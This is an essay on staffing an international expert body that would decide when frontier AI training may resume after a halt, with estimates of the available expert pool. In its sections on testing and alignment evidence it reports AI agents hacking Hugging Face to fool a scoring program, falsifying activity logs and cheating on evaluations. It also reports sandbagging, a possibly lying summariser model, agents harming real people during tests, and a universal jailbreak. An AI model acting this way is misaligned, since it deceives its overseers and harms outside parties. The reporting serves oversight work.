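# Staffing an international AI safety body when most frontier experts work for AI developers

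## The body, the restart decision and the staffing problem

A halt on frontier training is an agreement among states to stop training the most capable AI systems. In training, a developer feeds a model very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Only a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, train models at or near the most capable level of the day. These are the frontier developers, or "the companies" for short. A halt could allow the companies to keep selling their existing models.

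No group of states has agreed to a halt, though draft treaties have existed since 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and noted that few concrete drafts existed. Sixteen months later, there were enough proposals for Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) to compare their points of agreement and disagreement in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

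Ending a halt on frontier AI training requires a restart decision, the judgment that training may resume, either in general or for a particular run. If states give this decision to an international expert body, most of the people who understand these systems will be employees of the companies whose training has stopped. Without them, the body may not understand what it is ruling on, but if it includes them, it will put the question to people whose current or former employers would gain from a restart.

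### What a halt forbids and what a restart asks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence under present conditions, has published the fullest account of how a halt might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the halt by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. The agreement would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Models that predate the agreement would face a tighter ceiling of 10²³ on further training. DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed limit. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the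 lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would rather have set the limit by what a system can do, but they settled for operations because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. This choice matters for staffing because inspectors can enforce a ceiling on operations by tracking chips, power use and code, which is hard work but mostly measurement. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Measurements can't establish whether these conditions have been met, so the body needs people who can judge whether the research holds up.

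The restart decision described so far would raise or remove the ceiling for everyone. A restart decision can also concern a single run, and the MIRI draft has several clauses of this kind. If monitoring finds worrying abilities or behaviour, the agreement's technical body may order a pause "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed". If a government discovers a run above the ceiling, it must stop the run, which may resume only with the technical body's approval. The technical body may also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology. The general decision depends on the state of a science, much of which is public, but a decision on one run depends on a particular company's code, data and test results, most of which the company will want to keep secret.

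Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a statement in which a group of scientists from China and the West suggested something close to the second form. Under their suggestion, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before further training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A company seeking a restart would presumably submit something similar.

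The body could mistakenly approve a dangerous run or refuse a sound request, perhaps for years. The second mistake is easier to overlook. Refusals mean forgoing benefits, and they also weaken the halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk that someone is cheating against the risk of abandoning the agreement and racing.

The body would have a panel, whose members vote on the restart decision, and would employ technical staff, who test models and prepare the evidence but do not vote. The two groups may need different staffing rules. Someone who left a company last year might be the right person to design a test for a hidden ability but a poor choice to cast the deciding vote on that company's request. Separating the roles has limits, though, because if panel members cannot understand the staff's reports, the staff in effect make the decision.

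### How published proposals would staff the body

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, governments control the body. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person at any time. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose seven divisions include one for technical reviews and one for research controls. Each Council member can veto the Body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors must also both give written approval, on site, before any run in the monitored range begins. The article that creates these offices sets no qualifications for the Director-General or the staff, and has no rule about people who come from the companies.

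*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the advocacy group ControlAI, starts from the prohibition. It seeks a response to the risk of human extinction that would hold for at least 20 years, coordinated by states so that no single power imposes it on the rest. It begins with national measures and goes on to international institutions. An earlier design from the same circle bears more directly on staffing. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a multinational consortium for democratic oversight of advanced AI, a global cap on computing power, and "affirmative" safety evaluations before critical experiments. In these evaluations, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptably low, rather than a regulator having to show that it is too high. Someone outside the company still has to be able to recognize a bad proof. A consortium that did frontier research itself would in time train such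 people, but it would first have to recruit experts, most of whom work for AI developers.

Academic writers on international institutions have thought most about the experts themselves. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager, describe four possible institutions. The one closest to an expert panel is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build scientific consensus and leave decisions to governments. They want it to choose highly competent experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development", and to keep a clear buffer between those experts and policymakers. Ideally, its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation, while scientists would predominate in its working groups. They warn that broad representation may limit the commission's scientific success.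 The climate panel they use as a model drew on 234 scientists from 66 states and 14,000 papers for a recent assessment. AI risk has no comparable literature to shield experts from political pressure.

Discussing a separate institution, a joint safety research project, Ho and colleagues caution that drawing safety researchers away from the companies may not be worthwhile. Any recruiter would face the same problem. A halt would reduce it somewhat, since the companies' safety teams would no longer have to keep up with a stream of stronger models. The paper's own byline illustrates how hard it is to separate experts from the companies. Of its eleven authors, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and one was a contractor for OpenAI. These ties don't discredit the analysis, but a strict rule against them would have excluded nearly half of the authors.

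The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly pairs a council for the key political decisions with a commission for scientific advice, and adds an agency to set and monitor standards. A panel whose vote settled the matter would therefore have more power than the experts in the convention or in the proposals by MIRI and by Ho and colleagues. That would make the choice of its members politically contested.

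### What exists in late November 2026

No international body can halt frontier training or allow it to restart. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall's *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) was still calling for a global AI agency. The main diplomatic movement since then has been between the United States and China. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

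Bessent announced the start of the dialogue in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This part of the dialogue is the most relevant to a future expert body, because American and Chinese testers who compared methods might come to understand, and perhaps believe, one another's results. Exchanging practices would still fall well short of making joint decisions. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification but not comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that even notification would probably need some dedicated technical staff, and that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

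At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent told CNBC that the concrete result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, puts the next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The published accounts do not mention a halt, so the body remains hypothetical, and anyone who wants to know how it might work has to look at institutions with smaller powers.

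Two existing expert panels come closest to such a body. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the panel writes an annual scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. It does not set or enforce rules. Its members must disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality.

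The European Union's counterpart works alongside a regulator. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts with two-year terms. They advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including how to classify and evaluate them. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The UN panel has no such formal power over a specific model. The AI Office decides how to respond to an alert, so the experts who raise it do not have to answer for stopping a company or letting it proceed.

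### Competent and trusted

A panel is competent if it can tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one. A panel that refused every request would never approve a dangerous run, but it would still fail this test because it could not recognise a good argument when a company produced one. Fame doesn't guarantee competence either, since a panel of distinguished computer scientists might miss a flaw that would be obvious to someone who had trained a large model the year before.

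A panel is trusted if those bound by its decision comply and stay in the agreement even when it goes against them, whatever they say in public. Companies would find a refusal hardest to accept. A rival government would find an approval hardest, because a competitor's run would go ahead while its own companies waited. States with no frontier developer have a different grievance, since they share the danger and may see little of the profit. A veto can substitute for trust. Under the MIRI draft, either Washington or Beijing could block an approval it disliked, while every other government would have to rely on trust.

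In principle the two qualities support each other, since nobody would defer for long to a panel that plainly did not understand its subject. Here they conflict because the people with the most recent hands-on experience work mostly for the companies, which are concentrated in the United States and China. If the panel includes many of them, a refused company may distrust members who came from its competitors, and other governments may see an industry committee or a foreign one. If it excludes them all, the panel looks independent but depends on the applicant to explain the evidence. Widening the membership does not solve this by itself. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) for an international panel on AI safety called for experts from around the world so that governments would trust the research. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) found that political buy-in requires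 inclusion, and that inclusion reduces speed and clarity. It also found that rigorous peer review, which would make an assessment credible, excludes the companies' current proprietary information. A restart decision on a single run would depend on exactly that information.

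## What the panel and its staff must be able to judge

To rule on a company's request to restart a training run, the panel would have to judge what the run could produce, whether to trust the company's tests, whether the evidence of alignment is sound, whether containment and security are good enough, and whether the safety argument follows from the evidence. These questions require different skills. People learn most of these skills in universities, public institutes and security firms, but they learn at least one almost entirely inside the companies.

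### Doing the work and questioning those who do it

Most outsiders who study how frontier models are trained have never trained one. Whether that disqualifies them depends on what kind of expertise a judge needs. *Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, the skill to add to a field's own work, from interactional expertise, the ability to hold a serious technical conversation with the people who do that work. Peer review depends on the interactional kind, because reviewers rarely do exactly the work they are reviewing (Collins and Evans, *Expertise Revisited I*, 2015).

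Harry Collins tested the idea on himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he debated Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish argued that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already cut noise to the level LIGO needed, so LIGO's arms, a hundred times longer, would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling", a set-up LIGO would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring new noise, but he thought this would take hard work to fix and was not a fundamental obstacle.

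Many restart requests would resemble Barish's case. The company would argue that its safeguards worked on the last model and that the next model is much the same, only larger. A good panel member would ask what else changes besides size. Collins could ask that without being a physicist, but he had about five years of contact with the field and was drawing on objections from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. An outsider without such contacts inside the companies might never think to ask.

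Collins did not claim that this entitled him to decide. Barish had to answer for the detector, whereas Collins said that nothing depended on his own opinion. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue more generally in *Expertise revisited II* that, in many circumstances, people with only interactional expertise should not hold the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. That counts against a panel made up only of well-informed observers. But Collins suspected that interactional expertise might deserve more weight where a scientific finding affects public safety, as a restart decision would.

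The objection is a good reason to give some votes to people who have done the work, but it doesn't follow that every voter must have done it, or that all the relevant work happens in the companies. For example, someone at a public institute who designs a test that a model can't cheat on has contributory expertise in testing.

People can claim interactional expertise they don't have. Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists, and whether that person can tell which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his supposed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Other gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but a newcomer reading the journals would not have known that. A body choosing its panel could similarly give candidates several published safety arguments and ask which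 ones practitioners have abandoned, and why. Eminence is a poor substitute for interactional expertise. Collins and Evans cite the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose outdated expertise contributed to South Africa's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women.

### What the run could produce

Before a run starts, the evidence is a plan and the results of smaller experiments. Compute analysts can check how many operations the plan involves. Predicting the resulting model's abilities is much harder, which is why the MIRI draft limits operations.

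Outside forecasters can use trend lines, but these have underestimated progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. AISI also found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power on each task. A forecaster therefore has to consider how much computing power people will use to run a model, as well as how much the company will use to train it.

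A jump in capability is easier to measure after training than to predict. Irregular, a private security firm that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A restart panel would need an estimate of that jump before the run. Someone who has trained frontier models can judge whether the company's small experiments support its extrapolation, and whether a new training method is likely to break the trend. Experience inside a frontier developer is hard to replace here, because academics who train smaller models know the techniques but mostly hear about full-scale problems second-hand.

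The body could reduce its need for such people by approving a run in stages and testing the unfinished model at each one, so that test results replace part of the forecast. This would work only if the stages were short enough for the tests to catch a dangerous ability soon after it appeared, and if the model stayed contained in the meantime.

### Whether to believe the tests

Test results can overstate or understate a model's abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. The tests may also be too easy. The simulated networks on which AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

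Catching such problems takes people who can read long records of a model's actions and understand the statistics. It also takes specialists in the danger being tested. For example, OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a "Critical" model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Only someone who knows how companies and governments defend their networks can say which systems count as well protected.

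Outsiders have done this work well. AISI's team needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeated its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. A restart decision would often depend on whether such a fix works.

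A right to access the exact version the company intends to use would have solved that problem, but better testers would not have. Outside testers depend less on the developer when they can download the model. For example, AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

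AISI has shown that a public institute can bring together leaders from AI companies and researchers from elsewhere and, within about two years, find faults that a developer had missed. Its record doesn't quite prove that people can learn testing entirely outside the companies, since its early recruits included leaders from Google DeepMind.

### Whether the evidence of alignment holds up

An investigation in August 2026 is the fullest example of outsiders judging how a frontier model behaves. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan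 Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some agents had also learned to falsify parts of their activity records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them obvious, small-scale tests.

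The investigators checked how complete their data was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could make that check only because OpenAI had invited them back. On their first two visits they had worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and on the third they received almost 1,200, some of which they had already seen.

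OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, agreed the list of seven questions, and could redact any information that was not public. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained that model. The investigation shows that outsiders can establish what a frontier system did, but because of these limits it doesn't show whether they could also have explained why.

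A restart decision would depend largely on what caused the behaviour, since the company would be promising that the next model will not behave the same way. In a post that came before the investigators' report, METR said a fuller inquiry would include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

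The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Collins and Evans observed in 2002 that people one step removed from a scientific dispute tend to be more certain than those involved in it, because they learn of it through simplified accounts. A panel that read only summaries, whether written by people or machines, would be in the same position. Its members need the time and skill to read the raw records.

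They must also understand that a clean test record proves little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures does not show a model is reliable across settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. People can learn to weigh such evidence in universities, nonprofits and public institutes if they can study strong models. Someone who has trained models with reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards, is better able to trace a behaviour to its cause.

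### Whether containment and security are good enough

The agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated through Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI had made available to them. Security engineers in many industries know the danger of a shared service that connects supposedly separate systems, so much of the expertise the body needs here exists outside AI. Its engineers would still have to learn how a particular company trains and stores its models. The published investigation does not show how well outsiders can judge a developer's security, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the breach from the investigation.

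AISI has had a containment failure of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation in which the agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. AISI has since strengthened its test environment and says more work remains. The body would test models at least as capable, so it would need security staff to contain its own tests as well as inspectors to examine the companies' defences.

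### Whether the safety argument follows

A safety case can fail despite sound evidence if a step is missing between the evidence and the conclusion. Other industries use safety cases too, so assessors can learn to find such gaps without working in AI. AISI has published a template for "inability" arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. An assessor would see at once that such an argument fails if the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but would need a tester to judge how likely that is.

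Collins and Evans say that managers of large scientific projects have "referred expertise", meaning hands-on experience in a related field that has taught them what good work involves. They also warn that scientists' views on distant fields usually rest on simplified accounts. An experienced safety assessor from another industry should therefore examine the structure of the argument and leave its technical premises to others.

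None of these skills can settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. Collins and colleagues place questions of preference and priority in a "political phase", where people have a say because they have a stake in the outcome. If the agreement between states did not define an acceptable level of risk, panel members would have to choose one themselves, and their training gives them no special claim to do so.

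### The roles, and how the EU's list compares

| Role | What the person must judge | Can people learn it outside a frontier developer? | Closest field in the EU call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scientist | Whether small experiments support the forecast for the full run | Only in part, on smaller models | None |
| Compute and forecasting analyst | The size of the run and the likely growth in ability | Yes | Compute measurement; evaluation, which includes forecasting |
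| Capability tester | Whether results reflect what the model can do | Yes, with access to models | Evaluation |
| Misuse specialist | Whether an ability matters in hacking, biology or chemistry | Yes | Misuse risks; cyber offence |
| Alignment researcher | Whether good behaviour will persist, and what caused bad behaviour | Largely, but tracing causes requires training records | Emergent risks; technical mitigations |
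| Security engineer | Whether models, their weights and the tests stay contained | Mostly | Provider cybersecurity |
| Safety-case assessor | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Yes | Risk assessment |

The right-hand column comes from the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which listed eight fields. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one field, a PhD or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact. The fields cover most of what a restart panel would need, though some topics within them, such as economic impact, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, would matter little to a restart.

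The call's list of expertise has no field for training large models. That makes sense for a panel that mostly advises on models that companies have already built. Members may raise alerts and carry out evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), but they aren't asked to predict the result of a training run that hasn't started. A restart body that copied the list would lack the people best able to make that prediction.

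Collins and colleagues regard the choice of relevant fields as a technical judgement that experts can get wrong. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures in north-west England. Government scientists treated the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation, and overlooked farmers who knew how sheep used the land. Collins and colleagues would give the choice of fields to practitioners together with social scientists who understand expertise. On a restart body, the practitioners should include people who have watched large training runs go wrong.

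### An illustration: 25 seats and 150 technical staff

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any treaty draft or existing body. In this example, the 150 technical staff work in five groups of 30, each with the same mix of specialists. Four groups review requests while the fifth maintains the tests and protects the body's own systems, and the groups rotate between these roles. If each review takes one group four months, the body can complete twelve a year. Four months is a guess, based on METR's view that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months.

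| Role | Panel seats | Of these, people who have worked at a frontier developer | Technical staff | Of these, people who have worked at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scientists | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Compute and forecasting analysts | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Capability testers | 4 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Misuse specialists | 4 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Alignment researchers | 5 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
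| Security engineers | 3 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Safety-case assessors | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **7** | **150** | **40** |

The seven panel members with company experience could challenge a weak forecast, but they would fall short of the 13 votes needed for a majority. At least three voters would specialise in each of the five questions, so at least two would remain if one stepped aside because of a tie to the applicant. Testers would be the largest staff group because every stage of every run would need testing and the body could recruit and train most of them without relying on the companies. Five of the 40 would come from the companies, since developers know best how to get the strongest performance out of their own models.

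The training scientists would be the hardest to find, and the plan needs 24 of them, all with company experience. Without them, the body could still count operations, test finished models, inspect security and check the logic of a safety case, but it would have to rely on the company's own forecast of what the training run would produce.

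## How many qualified people work outside the companies

The illustrative body has 25 panel members and 150 technical staff. Of these 175 people, 47 must have worked at a frontier developer, including 24 training scientists. The other 128 need no company experience. Nobody keeps a register of people who have trained, tested or secured a frontier model, so any estimate of whether the body could fill these posts has to start from counts of new PhDs, safety researchers and staff at public institutes.

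### Where new AI PhDs go

The common claim that about 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry is about right for 2023 and a little high for 2024. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives that figure for 2023. The main primary source is an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, most recently the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the survey to track AI graduates separately. Of the 388 new AI PhDs who went into industry, academia or government in 2023, 278 (72%) chose industry. In 2024, 288 of 442 (65%) did, or 63% if the total includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else.

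Industry's share of new AI PhDs peaked at 77% in 2022, then fell because university hiring grew faster. Companies hired 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while universities went from 79 to 145. The shift towards universities may already be reversing. For computing as a whole, the Computing Research Association found that industry's share of PhD graduates from a fixed group of 63 departments fell to 55% in 2024 and rose to 61% in 2025. Departments did not know where more than a quarter of all 2025 graduates had gone.

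These shares are a weak guide to how many qualified people work outside the companies, because "industry" includes every private employer and a graduate who took a university post in 2024 has probably never worked on a frontier training run. The number of new AI PhDs entering government is a better guide, and in 2024 it was nine for the United States and Canada together. The body's 150 technical staff would equal almost seventeen years of that intake, although many of them would not need a PhD in AI.

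### Safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists 67 active organisations and estimates that they have the equivalent of 604 full-time staff doing technical work on AI safety. The author made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

The least reliable part of the count is the number of people at the companies. The author put Google DeepMind's safety researchers at 30, while one commenter thought the team had more than 40. Another was surprised at how few the author had listed for Anthropic. The author had counted only teams that work on safety full time, and acknowledged that this could undercount companies that were growing quickly.

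The count also included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 staff. A commenter noticed that the author's revisions to past years had always gone up, and suggested that the current count might be 50–100% too low. That inference is shaky, because the author had switched to a simpler model that gives each organisation its present size in every past year, which raises the old figures even if today's are correct. Still, a search based on LinkedIn and team pages probably misses many researchers in China. A total of 600 to 1,200 people seems reasonable, and if a third to a half of them work for the companies, between 300 and 800 do not.

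### Public institutes and nonprofits

AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in May and described it as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind. The illustrative body would therefore need about 50% more technical staff than AISI, which took nearly three years to build with a prime minister's support.

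AISI is also the best test of how much an outside body can learn about training. AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies share some methods and withhold the details. Competition gives them a reason to do so, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, observes that it keeps much knowledge of frontier capabilities secret. AISI can hire people who learned about training at a company, but it can't easily teach the subject to others.

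AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If it spent its money as AISI does, it could employ about a dozen technical staff. The centre has lost people, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

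Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. The European Union has its AI Office, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research do closely related work. The estimate below assumes that the public institutes other than AISI, including the AI Office and China's institutes, together employ one to three times as many technical staff as AISI. This is a guess, and China's share is the hardest to check from outside.

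Public institutes can't always use the experts they find. In Britain, the lengthy and restrictive security clearance process can prevent people who haven't lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. An international body would face this problem with most of its staff unless its member states agreed on a common clearance.

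### Company money and company computers

University researchers are the obvious alternative to company staff, but many have financial links to the technology industry. A 2021 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's earlier practice. The comparison concerns influence that needs no explicit agreement, since a researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid certain questions without being asked.

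A list of grants would now miss some of the companies' support, because some of it comes as AI model credits. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits to a British biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is putting £100 million into the programme's new laboratory and £65 million into disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their list price, but at that price the companies are giving more than the state. A scientist at the laboratory could rely on OpenAI's models every day and have no payment from the company to declare.

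Google and OpenAI support the AI Index, which publishes statistics on the AI workforce, and employees of AI companies write parts of it, as Quartz points out. These ties show how hard it would be to find AI researchers with no company link, though they are no reason to doubt the PhD figures, which come from university departments.

Chipmakers also have an interest in a restart, because it would let the frontier developers buy more chips. The US National Science Foundation is spending $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel plan to support the participants, according to *AI, Statistics, STEM, and a Symposium*. A rule that covered only money from the developers would miss these companies.

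A rule against all such support would exclude a large part of the field, but a rule against only personal payments and direct grants would exclude far fewer people. The estimate for researchers without company experience therefore assumes that 60% to 90% of them would pass.

### An estimate of the pool

The estimate of people with frontier experience starts with the companies' own staff. A commenter on the LessWrong post said OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, up from about 300 in 2021. Many of them work in sales, management or product development. If one in six has trained, tested or secured frontier models, OpenAI has about 500 people with frontier experience, and if one in three has, it has about 1,000. Assuming that all the companies together have four to six times as many such people as OpenAI, the low estimate is 2,000 (four times 500) and the high estimate is 6,000 (six times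 1,000). The middle estimate is 4,000.

Some people with frontier experience have left frontier developers for universities, institutes, nonprofits or other businesses. For every 100 current employees with such experience, the assumed number of these leavers is 5 in the low case, 10 in the middle case and 15 in the high case. Leavers who joined another frontier developer count as current employees.

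The next step removes people with disqualifying financial ties. People who leave a company often keep shares in it, and others live on company grants or consulting fees. The three cases use assumed pass rates of 40%, 55% and 70%. The rate depends partly on the rules, because people can give up some ties. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute.

Finally, the cases assume that 10%, 20% and 40% of the people who remain would take the job, which might mean moving country, accepting much lower pay and giving up later work at a company.

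| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with frontier experience | 2,100 | 4,400 | 6,900 |
| After removing current employees of the companies | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| After removing people with disqualifying funding or shares | 40 | 220 | 630 |
| After removing people unwilling to move | 4 | 44 | 252 |
| Of these, training scientists (assumed to be one in four) | 1 | 11 | 63 |

The body needs 47 people with company experience. In the low case it could hardly open, in the middle case it falls just short, and in the high case it has plenty of choice. The middle case is worse than it looks because it supplies only 11 of the 24 training scientists needed. If four of them took the panel seats, seven would be left for the technical staff. The plan gives each review group four training scientists, so the body could fully staff one group and complete three reviews a year instead of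 twelve.

The size of the pool depends most on how many people are willing to move. Varying only that assumption in the middle case gives a pool of 22 to 88 people. Varying only the number of company employees, or only the proportion who have left, gives 22 to 66, and varying only the share who meet the financial rules gives 32 to 56. The body can also influence willingness through pay and terms of service. All of these figures assume that former employees may serve. If states barred anyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer, the pool would be empty in every case.

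The outlook is better for the 128 posts that need no company experience. About 71 are for forecasters, misuse specialists, security engineers and safety-case assessors, whom the body could recruit mostly from other fields. The remaining 57 are for capability testers and alignment researchers, who would have to come from the public institutes and the pool of safety researchers outside the companies.

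The low case counts 300 qualified people outside the companies, assuming the LessWrong count already includes the institutes' staff. If 60% pass the rules on money and 10% of those are willing to join, the body gets 18. The high case adds 400 institute staff to 800 researchers, and if 90% pass and 40% of those are willing, the body gets 432. A middle case of 600 people, with three-quarters passing and a fifth of those willing, gives 90. That is enough for 57 posts, but the body would be taking people from the institutes that test models now. AISI would lose some of its best staff just as governments came to depend on test results.

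During a long halt, safety researchers could go on working with existing models, so their numbers could grow. But nobody would be training new frontier models, inside or outside the companies, so frontier experience would gradually become out of date. If "recent" means within three years, nobody would have recent experience of a full-scale training run after a four-year halt. The body would therefore have to recruit its training scientists early and keep them.

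### Ways to enlarge the pool

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see how a company prepares a training run, what goes wrong and how staff respond, none of which appears in the finished model. If six companies each took five evaluators for a year, 30 people would gain this experience, more than the 24 training scientists the body needs. They would gain it only if the companies placed them with the teams that train models. A year with a safety team would make them better testers, but testers are easier to find than training scientists.

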